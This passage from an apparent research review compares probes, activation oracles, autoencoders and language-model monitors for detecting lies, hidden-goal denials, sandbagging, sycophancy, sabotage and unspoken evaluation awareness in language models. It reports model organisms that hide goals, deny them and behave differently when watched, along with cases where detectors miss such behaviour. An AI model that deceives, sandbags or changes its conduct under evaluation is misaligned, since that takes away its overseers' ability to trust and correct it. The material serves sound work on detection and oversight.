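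The researchers removed the chain of thought, which often stated the goal openly, and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" with the answer "Yes." The oracle, a pre-release version from the research lab Transluce, read activations from this text and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the assistant had been truthful. Its score was the probability of "No" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No." It had no training examples from this task.

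The researchers used their large collection of true and false statements to train a separate set of probes on each organism's activations. The main probe, called the axial probe, is a small transformer, so the headline comparison does not involve a linear probe. But the researchers also tested a linear ensemble, which averages the scores of linear probes at several layers. The last column of the table is a self-report score, which requires no detector. It is the difference between the log-probabilities that the organism assigns to "No" and "Yes" when asked the follow-up question. All the figures are AUROCs.

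| Hidden behavior | Oracle | Transformer probe | Linear ensemble | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Underperforms in mathematics | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
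| Assumes the user is a man | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Promotes a cloud provider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The oracle's lead over the transformer probe comes from the mathematics organism and the two that make assumptions about gender. The probe was ahead on the organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, and there was no clear difference on the other four. The oracle's largest advantages over the linear ensemble were on the same three organisms where it beat the transformer probe.

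Some practical differences also don't show up in AUROC. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, the oracle caught a median of 43 percent of the lies and the transformer probe 40 percent. On the mathematics organism, where the oracle's AUROC was 0.17 higher, the oracle caught only 6 percent and the probe 5 percent. On the organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, the oracle caught 13 percent and the probe 42 percent, a much larger gap than the AUROCs suggest. The oracle's clearest practical advantage was on the organism that assumes the user is a man, where it caught 88 percent of the lies and the probe 25 percent.

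Hollinsworth and colleagues say the comparison is not like for like. The oracle read all 64 layers at every position, whereas the transformer probe read six layers over the last user and assistant turns, and the linear ensemble read only the last token. The oracle is also a far larger model. It had one disadvantage, which was that it had trained on activations from the original Qwen model, while the team had fitted the probes to each organism. The oracle needed no labelled lies from the researchers, but it had already trained on a lot of other data.

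The way this oracle reads activations may matter as much as its size. At every layer, the software replaced the residual stream at the oracle's placeholders with the organism's recorded activations, so the oracle could draw on almost everything the organism had computed. This is close to asking the organism itself, with different fine-tuning. The self-report scores fit this interpretation. They were high on both gender organisms, where the transformer probe struggled, and the oracle equalled or slightly beat them on all eight organisms. The oracle's lead over self-report was only 0.03 at the median, so self-report, which needs neither activations nor training, does nearly as well when the organism's token probabilities are available.

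Four probe designs of very different capacity all had median scores between 0.89 and 0.91, as one would expect if the information in the activations limited them. But the oracle scored 0.99 and 0.98 on the gender organisms, which shows that the full set of activations contained more information than any of the probes had found. The probes may not have read the layers or tokens that held the missing information, or their training data may not have taught them to recognise it.

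The text can also make a large difference. When the researchers put an example of the hidden behavior in the previous turn, the transformer probe's AUROC on the mathematics organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Without this reminder, the organism may not have been representing its goal clearly when it denied having it, in which case even a better detector would have had little to find. The researchers also suggest that the probe may have scored lower because this organism tends to reason "I am trained to do X" rather than "I do X", which the probe may treat differently. They did not report the oracle's score with the reminder.

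### Whether pressure changed an answer

A researcher who uses an NLA as a detector has to find the answer in its description. Sood's independent 2026 blog study, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, tried this with two of the smaller released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. It tested whether their descriptions reveal that social pressure has changed a model's response.

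He put each question to the model twice, once unchanged and once with pressure towards one of the options. In some trials a fictional person stated a preference, in others the prompt included a claim that most people had chosen the option, and in others it began with four example questions that all had the same letter as their answer. A trial counted as swayed if the model's answer changed to the option the pressure favored. Most tests used 200 questions from international opinion surveys, which have no correct answer. On a factual question, a changed answer might mean that the model had corrected a mistake.

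The NLA received one activation, from the last token of the prompt that contained the pressure. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the resulting descriptions, and a linear probe on the activations. Both used the same labels, and he tested both only on held-out questions, which makes this one of the better-matched comparisons. However, it measures how much a word-counting classifier can learn from the descriptions, and a careful human reader might learn more.

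On the survey questions, the classifier identified the model's answer from the descriptions with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and 0.992 at best. It identified the option the pressure favored with AUROCs of 0.814 and 0.922 in the two cases with enough data. But it detected whether the pressure had changed the answer only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.577 to 0.601. The next table compares these last scores with those of other predictors for two kinds of pressure.

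| What the classifier saw | A person's stated opinion | "Most people chose this" |
|---|---|---|
| The NLA's description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| Only the model's answer | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| One dimension of the activation | 0.490 | 0.765 |
| The whole activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The answer alone has some predictive value because a swayed trial, by definition, ends in the favored option. The descriptions added no predictive value beyond the answer. The linear probe did better than the descriptions on every dataset Sood tested, by 0.06 to 0.28, so the activation contained information about the change that the classifier couldn't get from the text. The gap depended heavily on the kind of pressure, and even the probe did poorly when the pressure was a person's stated opinion.

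On a separate sycophancy dataset, the descriptions did much better, with AUROCs of 0.829 to 0.920. Sood suspects this dataset is easier. It has only 32 distinct claims, and the pressure worked in 47 percent of trials, compared with 6 to 23 percent on the survey questions. In the Qwen test with the claim about most people, the text of the question alone predicted the change better than the NLA's description of the activation did, with an AUROC of 0.614.

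Sood's explanation is that training never rewarded the NLA for mentioning the change. To test this, he added a sentence to each of 200 descriptions saying either that the user's opinion had moved the model or that the model had reached its own conclusion, and ran the edited descriptions through the reconstructor. True sentences improved the reconstruction no more than false ones, and both were worse than an unrelated sentence of similar length. This is consistent with the training Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed, which rewards only accurate reconstruction. The test is not conclusive, because a stock sentence in an unfamiliar style may confuse the reconstructor whether or not it is true. Sood proposes adding a reward for reporting the change, which would test the explanation directly.

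Studies of verbalizers often use a language model to judge the descriptions, and Sood tested whether such a judge was reliable. He showed it pairs of descriptions, one from a swayed trial and one from an unswayed trial with the same answer, and asked which was which. The judge did well when he added a sentence that named the influence. He then planted a word in every swayed description and in no others, so the word alone was enough to get every pair right. The judge got 43.0 percent right with the Qwen descriptions and 70.5 percent with the Gemma ones, where guessing would give 50 percent.

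After this result, Sood used word-based classifiers instead of the judge for his main experiments. The planted-word test is somewhat harsh, because the word was unrelated to influence and a judge that had not seen labelled pairs had no basis for associating it with one side. But a classifier trained on labelled descriptions would have found the word immediately. So when a judge finds no sign of a property in a verbalizer's output, the output may still contain a pattern that separates the classes.

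Sood warns against using his results to rank probes and NLAs as monitors, because he trained only the probe for this exact question. That is fair, but his word-based classifier had the same labels as the probe, and they did not make up for what the NLA descriptions left out. He couldn't run the larger released NLAs, which are for models with 27 and 70 billion parameters and may leave out less.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

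Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Developers usually look for this recognition in the chain of thought, but that doesn't help if a model stops mentioning it. A detector that reads activations might still work, but researchers have had no way to check one, because they lack labels showing which prompts a model recognised as tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that provides these labels.

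They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the section sign, §, to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most mentions of the sign and of evaluation from the model's reasoning. A system prompt saying that the interaction was not an evaluation cut the share of answers with the sign to below 1 percent on every dataset, and one saying that it was an evaluation raised the share on one set of harmful requests from 5 to 94 percent. Without either statement, the model responded mostly to the format of test questions, adding the sign on nearly all multiple-choice exam questions but rarely on harmful requests from a safety test.

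The researchers then used activations from before the sign appeared to predict whether the model would produce it. They compared three kinds of method:

- Ten linear probes. The best used a difference-in-means direction, from examples where the original model's reasoning didn't acknowledge a test to examples where it did.
- An activation oracle, which had to say whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The score was the difference between the logits of the two answers.
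- The Jacobian Lens, a relative of the logit lens. It replaces all the later layers with a single matrix, which records how small changes in the activation affect the final layer on average, and so converts an activation into probabilities for words. The researchers compared the probabilities of words about evaluation and words about deployment, which requires no labels.

They built all three on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. Each did best on the activation just before the model started reasoning. The table gives the AUROC of each method's best version at that point, on ordinary user conversations (WildChat), a set of reasoning problems (BBH) and two datasets designed for studying evaluation awareness.

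| Dataset | Linear probe | Activation oracle | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.562 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.716 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.702 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.517 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.717 |

By median, the Jacobian Lens came first, the linear probe second and the oracle last, but Donnelly and colleagues consider none of them reliable. The order changed from one dataset to the next. The probe was far better than the oracle on WildChat and far worse on EvalAwareBench, and both differences are much too large to be chance. On Triggers, all three performed about as well as guessing.

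The BBH scores deserve little weight. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a detector could score well on BBH without detecting test awareness. Without BBH, the medians for the same three detectors are 0.527 for the probe, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.657 for the Jacobian Lens, which puts the oracle slightly ahead of the probe.

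Choosing the best version of each method after seeing the results also somewhat inflates all the scores. The researchers tried 10 probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens and 18 ways of reading the oracle's answer. To measure this effect for the oracle, they switched off its adapter, which leaves the original Qwen model. With the same choice of 18 ways to read its answer, that model reached a median of 0.580, so the oracle's training added only about 0.05.

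The probe was at a disadvantage because it was trained on cases in which the original model mentioned a test in its reasoning, but evaluated on cases in which a retrained model did not mention it. The oracle's disadvantage was that it had no labelled examples of either kind. A linear probe trained on the section sign would show how much of the information about the test was available before the model began to reason. Without that result, a low score could mean either that a tool missed the information or that the information was not yet present.

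## Whether detectors hold up on new kinds of data

Most comparisons give the linear probe an advantage, because it is trained on labeled data much like the test data. Verbalizers and language models that simply read the text don't depend on those labels, so their performance should drop less when the data change. Probes do sometimes transfer very badly, but language models have often done badly on the same new data. Researchers have improved on simple linear probes mostly by using better training data or probes that read more tokens and layers.

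### Nine tasks about written reasoning

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) compares trained classifiers with GPT-5.2. Eight of its nine tasks concern the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, and one concerns conversations with Gemma 3 27B. The classifiers were linear, attention and SAE probes, plus a word-frequency classifier. The word-frequency classifier and GPT-5.2 used only the text. GPT-5.2 received a task description, sometimes with a handful of labelled examples, and gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 100.

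The researchers tested every method on familiar and new data. For example, they trained detectors to recognise sycophancy in moral judgments, then also tested them on sycophancy in Qwen's judgments of whether Reddit comments were sarcastic. For the first two tasks in the table, the researchers kept the test items the same and changed the training data. On six of the nine tasks, the best method that didn't use a language model as a judge beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor. The table covers the seven tasks with two possible answers.

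| What the detector had to predict | Test items | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Qwen is about to stop reasoning | 58 | Probes far ahead of GPT-5.2 |
| Whether Gemma will use a shutdown command in its next reply | 100 | Linear and SAE probes ahead |
| Whether a chain of thought will raise or lower the confidence Qwen later reports | 88 | All near chance or worse |
| Whether Qwen agreed only to please the user | 4,633, from 98 comments | Probes and GPT-5.2 near chance |
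| Whether Qwen followed a hint attributed to a Stanford professor | 1,196, from 20 questions | Attention probe ahead |
| Whether Qwen's answer is unusual for that question | 660, from 22 questions | Most near chance |
| Whether Qwen's reasoning is unusually long for that question | 200 | GPT-5.2 and the attention probe about level |

The probes' clearest win was on predicting when reasoning will end. The researchers cut Qwen's reasoning off just before it stated an answer and had it continue from there 50 times. They kept an item only if at least 45 continuations agreed, either ending within 20 to 60 tokens or going on for more than 200. They trained one set of classifiers on mathematics puzzles and another on chemistry, ethical dilemmas and other material, then tested both on mathematics puzzles. Even the probes trained on the other material all had AUROCs above 0.90. With 29 positives and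 29 negatives, the standard error is about 0.04, so the test shows that the probes work but is too small to rank them.

GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on the same test because it nearly always predicted that the reasoning would end. When the researchers set its threshold on chemistry questions, it flagged 93 percent of the items, though only half were positive. Its true and false positive rates therefore added up to 1.86. At best, the true positive rate was 1 and the false positive rate 0.86, which gives a g-mean² of 1 × (1 − 0.86) = 0.14, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. GPT-5.2's numerical scores also ranked the items poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.62 even in the version of the test with familiar data.

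Much of the classifiers' advantage may come from their labeled training examples, so these results don't show that reading activations is better than reading text. Each classifier for this task had 46,160 training examples, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most, and Ivanova and colleagues say this gives the classifiers a natural advantage. They also looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 does poorly, so winning six out of nine is weak evidence about tasks in general. Only the attention probe and the word-frequency classifier, which has no access to activations, had median scores on new data that were significantly above chance.

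### When the ranking transfers but the threshold does not

A probe can rank positives above negatives on a new kind of text and still misclassify texts because its threshold was set on familiar data. Suppose the negatives in the familiar data score between 0.1 and 0.3 and the positives between 0.5 and 0.6, so the researcher sets the threshold at 0.4. On the new kind of text, every score rises by 0.35. The positives still score above all the negatives, so the AUROC is 1, but every score is now above the threshold, so the probe flags every text and its g-mean² is 0.

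Something like this happened on several of the nine tasks. In one, a simulated user kept telling Gemma that its answers were wrong, and Gemma could type a shutdown command if it became frustrated. The linear and SAE probes had much better g-mean² scores than GPT-5.2 for predicting when Gemma would use the command, but their AUROCs were similar to those of GPT-5.2's numerical scores. On sycophancy, the best methods scored above 0.8 on moral judgments but only about chance on sarcasm. Ivanova and colleagues attribute much of that drop to the thresholds. A small labelled sample of the new data could fix a threshold more easily than a poor ranking.

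The same problem affects predictions of quantities. On one of the two remaining tasks, detectors estimated how unsettled Qwen's answer was partway through its reasoning. The attention probe explained 42 percent of the variation on familiar questions. On new questions, every method, including the attention probe and GPT-5.2, did worse than always guessing the average. Qwen's answer was almost never unsettled on one of the new datasets and often unsettled on another, so a detector could have ranked the cases correctly and still given estimates that were too high or too low.

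A score can also fall on new data because the new data are harder. On the professor's hint, GPT-5.2 without examples scored 0.77 on familiar questions and 0.46 on new ones about everyday physical tasks. It had not trained on the familiar questions, so it had not learned a shortcut from them that could fail on the new ones, although its threshold may have worked less well there. Between the same two sets of questions, the word-frequency classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.40, while the attention probe rose from 0.60 to 0.67. The new test has only 20 separate questions, so the attention probe's lead could partly be luck.

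### Agents with interpretability tools

GPT-5.2 is a general-purpose model without access to activations, so it is only a rough stand-in for a verbalizer. Ivanova and colleagues tested no verbalizers in this comparison. An early five-task version, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, concluded that methods trained for a single task could do well, while off-the-shelf methods and language-model monitors generalized poorly. The later workshop version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, added human reviewers, GPT-style monitors with optimized prompts, and a language-model agent with interpretability tools. Narrow classifiers, the agent and the monitors each did best on different tasks, and the human reviewers often did no better than chance.

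The agent's wins are the best sign in this testbed that a general tool can beat a probe on new data. But the agent may have won by reasoning better about the text, not by reading activations in natural language. A test described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog separated these explanations by giving agents the same transcript with and without interpretability tools. The agents had to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behavior, and five calls to a tool that read the model's activations didn't improve their predictions.

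### How badly a probe can transfer

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested five probes for each of three behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B. Four were linear, each pairing difference-in-means or logistic regression with last-token or mean pooling, and the fifth was an attention probe. The ranges below run from the worst probe to the best.

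| Behavior | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new data | Positives caught at 1% false positives, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.95–1.00 | 0.57–0.72 | 2–8% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.89–1.00 | 0.69–0.77 | 2–7% |
| Sycophancy | 0.93–0.98 | 0.80–0.88 | 2–20% |

At a strict threshold, even the best deception probe would have missed more than 90% of lies. Three of the five probes had separated the familiar examples perfectly, so those results gave no sign of the failure.

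The result depends on the kind of deception the probes were trained on. For training, Bajwa and Poesio told the model that it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant, then gave it the same unfinished true statement either way. The probe therefore learned how the instruction changed the activations. One of the new datasets, AI Liar, has the same structure. A salesperson assistant says that a T-shirt is made of polyester, and only the system prompt determines whether this is a lie. Probes scored 0.82 to 0.99 on AI Liar. In the other dataset, Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers use different words, and the probes scored 0.55 to 0.71. Roleplaying supplies 742 of the 796 examples, so it largely determines the combined score in the table.

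The attention probe has more capacity than a linear probe but did no better on new kinds of data. It scored 0.685 on the combined deception data, compared with 0.722 for the best linear probe. It was also slightly behind on high-stakes situations, although it had scored best there on familiar data.

The study may understate how well probes can perform. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with logistic regression on a 70-billion-parameter model, and Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason their probes scored lower. Model size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When McKenzie and colleagues trained the same kind of high-stakes probe on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the AUROC rose only from 0.887 to 0.916, but Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored about 0.2 below McKenzie and colleagues' probe on a dataset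 that both groups used. Differences in the training data or the choice of layer or tokens probably contributed too.

### Which directions transfer

A probe that fails on new data might lack capacity, or it might have enough capacity but learn the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, separated these explanations with the same 8-billion-parameter model. They trained linear probes on Roleplaying and tested them on three other datasets. The probes' AUROCs were 0.706 when a simulated trader conceals insider trading in a report, 0.874 when the trader denies it when asked, and 0.606 when a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

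To look for better directions, Yoo and Skapars then used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the Roleplaying activations vary most. They trained linear probes on labelled examples from the new datasets, using only these directions, and got AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95. A weighted sum was therefore enough to detect deception in each dataset, and the original probes had failed because they learned the wrong weights from Roleplaying.

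Next, they searched for a small set of directions that would let a probe trained on Roleplaying work on other datasets using only those directions. They added one direction at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled examples from the new dataset, but always took the probe's weights from Roleplaying. With 8 to 15 directions, the probe nearly matched probes trained on the new datasets. Choosing the directions that the Roleplaying probe weighted most heavily didn't work. Those directions seem to represent surface features of the Roleplaying texts, while the directions that transfer seem to represent the contrast more abstractly.

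This search needs labels from the new dataset, which a developer often doesn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore gave a language model the eight Roleplaying examples that scored highest on each direction and the eight that scored lowest. The language model described the difference between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how well it was likely to generalize. No direction got a rating above 6, so they kept the 19 that got a 6 in two separate runs and trained a new linear probe on those.

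| Dataset | Original linear probe | Directions chosen from descriptions | Directions chosen with labels from the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Descriptions closed 78 percent of the gap on the trading reports and 25 percent on sandbagging. The 19 directions with the largest variance did much worse on both, so the improvement didn't come only from using fewer directions. The evidence covers only one model and one training dataset, but it shows that natural language can improve a detector even when the detector doesn't output text. The language model is used only once, before deployment, and the finished detector is still a linear probe that takes almost no compute to run.

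### More data and more capacity

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to fix poor transfer with a larger and more varied training set. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts end in a falsehood. When the last statement is false, the transcript itself nearly always shows that the assistant must know this, for example because a tool has just returned a different result, so the researchers can reuse the labels for any model.

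About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a new question added at the end. In these, an assistant gives an honest or deceptive answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". The label applies only to the last reply, so a lie followed by an admission counts as honest, and a probe can't score well just by detecting that the conversation contains a lie. The other transcripts come from deception games, pressure to lie and personas that behave badly. No family has more than 8,000 transcripts, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 1 percent of the labels are wrong.

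The table compares four probe designs, giving their sizes for the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-397B and their AUROCs on FIBS transcripts kept out of training.

| Probe | What it reads | Trained parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token, six layers separately | 25,000 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | One token, six layers separately | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| Covariance probe | The last user and assistant turns, six layers together | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
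| Axial probe | The last user and assistant turns, six layers together | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The MLP ensemble replaces each linear probe with a small neural network but reads the same activations, so the difference between the first two rows measures the effect of capacity alone. The covariance probe has half as many parameters as the MLP ensemble and still does far better. It compresses the activations at each token t into a short list of numbers, g_t, and computes

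C = (1/n) Σ (g_t − ḡ)(g_t − ḡ)ᵀ,

where n is the number of tokens and ḡ is the average list. An entry of C is large when two of the numbers rise and fall together from token to token, a pattern that a plain average would lose. The probe scores features of C together with an average over the tokens. The axial probe is the small transformer mentioned earlier. It applies attention across tokens and then across layers, repeating this four times.

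Reading more tokens and layers seems to have helped more than adding parameters, but the table somewhat exaggerates the linear probes' disadvantage. The two ensembles' figures are averages over their six separate probes, and combining the six scores may work better. The linear probes were also still improving at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, so better tuning would probably have raised their scores.

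Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the probes' training set from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts and tested the probes on sabotage by AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces. Performance was still improving at the largest size. Each smaller training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the gain came from having more examples of each. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on a second sabotage test, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read only the agents' actions.

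### The linear probe against the axial probe

All the tests in the next table differ in kind from the training data. Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra are large open-weight models.

| Test | Measure | Linear ensemble | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Kimi K3 | AUROC | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Sabotage by Kimi K3 | Caught at 1% false positives | 16% | 61% |
| Sabotage by Nemotron-3 Ultra | Caught at 1% false positives | 46% | 30% |
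| False statements on politically sensitive topics | AUROC, all but the smallest model | At least 0.98 | At least 0.98 |

The two probes also performed almost equally on the hidden-goal denials discussed earlier. All four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another on sabotage by most of the other larger models. Capacity and a wider view made a large difference for Kimi K3 but little for most of the others, and the linear ensemble did best of the four on Nemotron-3 Ultra at a strict threshold. Kimi K3's transcripts keep the agent's earlier reasoning, which might have explained the difference, but the axial probe gained no such advantage when the researchers kept the reasoning in Nemotron's transcripts.

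The axial and covariance probes also did consistently better on a test with multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked a model each question ten times to establish which answer it believed, then gave it a misleading answer key. The probes had to detect when the model's new answer contradicted its belief. For most models, the axial probe did this almost perfectly, but so did a measure of the model's tendency to answer "No" when asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key.

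That test, like most of the others, relied on a follow-up question. After each step by an agent, for instance, the software adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and runs the probe twice, once with "No" as the reply and once with "Yes". The final score is

s = f(transcript + "No") − f(transcript + "Yes"),

where f is the probe's score. If something about the transcript, such as its format, raises both scores by 0.2, the difference stays the same. This helps with the kind of shift that ruins a fixed threshold. The question also makes the model process the relevant information just before the probe reads it, as in the prompted probing of Tillman and Mossing. On the smallest Qwen model, changing the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33, while on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters the effect was at most 0.06.

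Even the best probe stopped working when the model talked to a different type of user. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The axial probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2 percent, but only 2 percent of the same model's denials to free users. They suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal, in which case there was no lie to detect. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would still have missed the goal.

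### What beats a linear probe

In these studies, the methods that beat a linear probe on new data were usually other detectors that give a score. The attention probe beat it on the professor's hint, and the axial and covariance probes beat it on Kimi K3 and on answers changed by a misleading key. All of these probes read more tokens than a last-token linear probe, and the axial and covariance probes also combined layers. In Yoo and Skapars's study, choosing better directions was enough to beat the linear probe, and the improved detector was itself linear.

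Natural language helped mainly in preparing these detectors. Researchers used descriptions to choose directions, and a follow-up question to bring out information the probe could read. Neither use requires a tool that answers in English. The main exception is the activation oracle that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on hidden-goal denials, although it read many more layers than the probes.

A fairer test of generality would train an expressive probe on one kind of data, give it and a verbalizer the same activations from another kind, and compare their scores. None of these studies ran that test. The existing results still favor first trying varied labels and probes that read more of the activations, since these improvements take fewer resources and have already recovered much of what narrow linear probes lose.

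## Whether verbalizers read the activations or the text around them

A verbalizer can answer correctly without learning anything from the activations it is supposed to read. Its score on a detection task then overstates what it gets from activations, which makes a comparison with a linear probe hard to interpret. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information privileged if people can get it from a model's internals but not by prompting the model. Several groups have tested whether verbalizers convey any such information.

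### Being right without reading the model's state

In text inversion, a verbalizer reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from them. Jakkli and colleagues, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, give the example of a model that mentions modular arithmetic just before it reconsiders its reasoning. An activation oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may have recovered only the phrase, which anyone with the transcript could read. Oracles are especially prone to this because most of their training examples involve predicting neighbouring tokens.

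A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. If it recovers a famous footballer's name from an activation, it can name his country whether or not the target model knows it. Jakkli and colleagues saw this with Chinese models that lie about politically censored topics. The oracle, a fine-tuned copy of one of these models, already knew the censored facts and answered at least as well without activations as with them.

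An answer can also be too vague to be wrong. For example, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any point in a mathematics problem. When Jakkli and colleagues queried an oracle at 77 points in 33 reasoning transcripts, an AI judge rated 49.4 percent of the answers vague or generic. Specific answers were often false. In one case, the model was counting the ways to arrange plates, but the oracle's answer described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

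Linear probes share only one of these three problems, text inversion. A probe for harmful requests might respond to traces of alarming words in the activation. A probe has no stored facts about footballers to draw on, although it can learn a misleading shortcut from its labels. It also can't benefit from vagueness, because a probe that gives every text the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Answering from the text alone

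Earlier work tested verbalizers on factual questions, such as which currency is used in a country named in the input. Li and colleagues repeated these tests on six kinds of fact and added a text-only baseline, in which the same model read the input and the question as ordinary text. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
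| Patchscopes, without training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither verbalizer beat the text-only baseline on average, so good scores on this benchmark are not evidence of privileged information.

Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild an input from its activations at one layer. They gave the rebuilt text, without any activations, to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the same questions. Its average accuracy was again 0.64. This shows that text inversion would be enough to reach that score, though it doesn't prove that the verbalizer works that way. When the rebuilding model had only one activation, its reconstructions were much worse and the answers less accurate.

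*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes text inversion an explicit part of its method. One model turns the activation into text without access to the question, and another model answers from that text alone. A leading question therefore can't influence the first model's text. The user can also read the reconstructed text that the answer is based on, although that text may still be wrong.

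Bauer and colleagues tried a more demanding text-only baseline, a second model trained on the same objective as their oracle but given all the preceding text instead of activations. Because the baseline was built from the target model, it could compute similar activations as it read. It performed about as well as the oracle. The researchers ran this test early in their project and are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, they say, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some information and help audit other models, but they would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

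### Facts that only the target model knows

Researchers can rule out text inversion by asking about something that is not in the text. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The verbalizer never saw this material. They gave it the target model's activations from prompts about a person and asked it for that person's attributes. The next table shows accuracy on country of origin for three versions of the dataset.

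| Version | How the facts relate to the names | Text only | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Facts fit the background a name suggests | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | The same facts, reassigned at random | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | Invented names and invented answers | 0% | 0% |

The 72 percent result did not hold when the facts no longer fit the names. With activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was evidently guessing what usually goes with a name. On the fantasy version, neither verbalizer gave a correct answer on any of the six attributes, although the target model had learned the facts.

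The researchers next taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer too, using a larger set of people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. Its accuracy, averaged over the attributes, rose to 24 percent, about the same as the 25 percent for a linear probe on the target model's activations. But the verbalizer also scored 27 percent on a target model that had never learned the facts, so those answers must have come from the verbalizer itself. The probe could not have memorised the facts, because it was tested on people who were not in its training data.

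Karvonen and colleagues had more success with activation oracles on their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, which had 100 people. The input was only "My name is" followed by a name. Across three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with the full training set. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, but oracles with less training did about as well on that model.

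Many of the facts applied to only three to five people, too few for Karvonen and colleagues to train a linear probe. They cite the 25 percent from Li and colleagues as the nearest comparison. This comparison favors the probe, which had labelled examples and chose among at most ten answers, while the oracle had neither advantage. The target models may also have stored the facts in a form that is hard to read. These models answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions.

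Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that verbalizers can read more than text in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of the four open models with released NLAs to play the secret-word game Taboo, each copy with its own word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They then ran the original models' NLAs on the copies without further training. The three copies of a model received identical prompts, which contained none of the secret words. The descriptions of the prompt tokens named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Text inversion can't produce different answers from the same text, and general knowledge would not favor the right word.

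However, fine-tuning a model on one secret may leave an unusually strong trace. Jakkli and colleagues found that their oracle was good at detecting a direction they had added to a model's activations. When they added a weak "pirate" direction, the oracle detected it even though a language model could not yet detect any change in the output. They suggest that model organisms may be easy to read for a similar reason.

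### The same words in a different context

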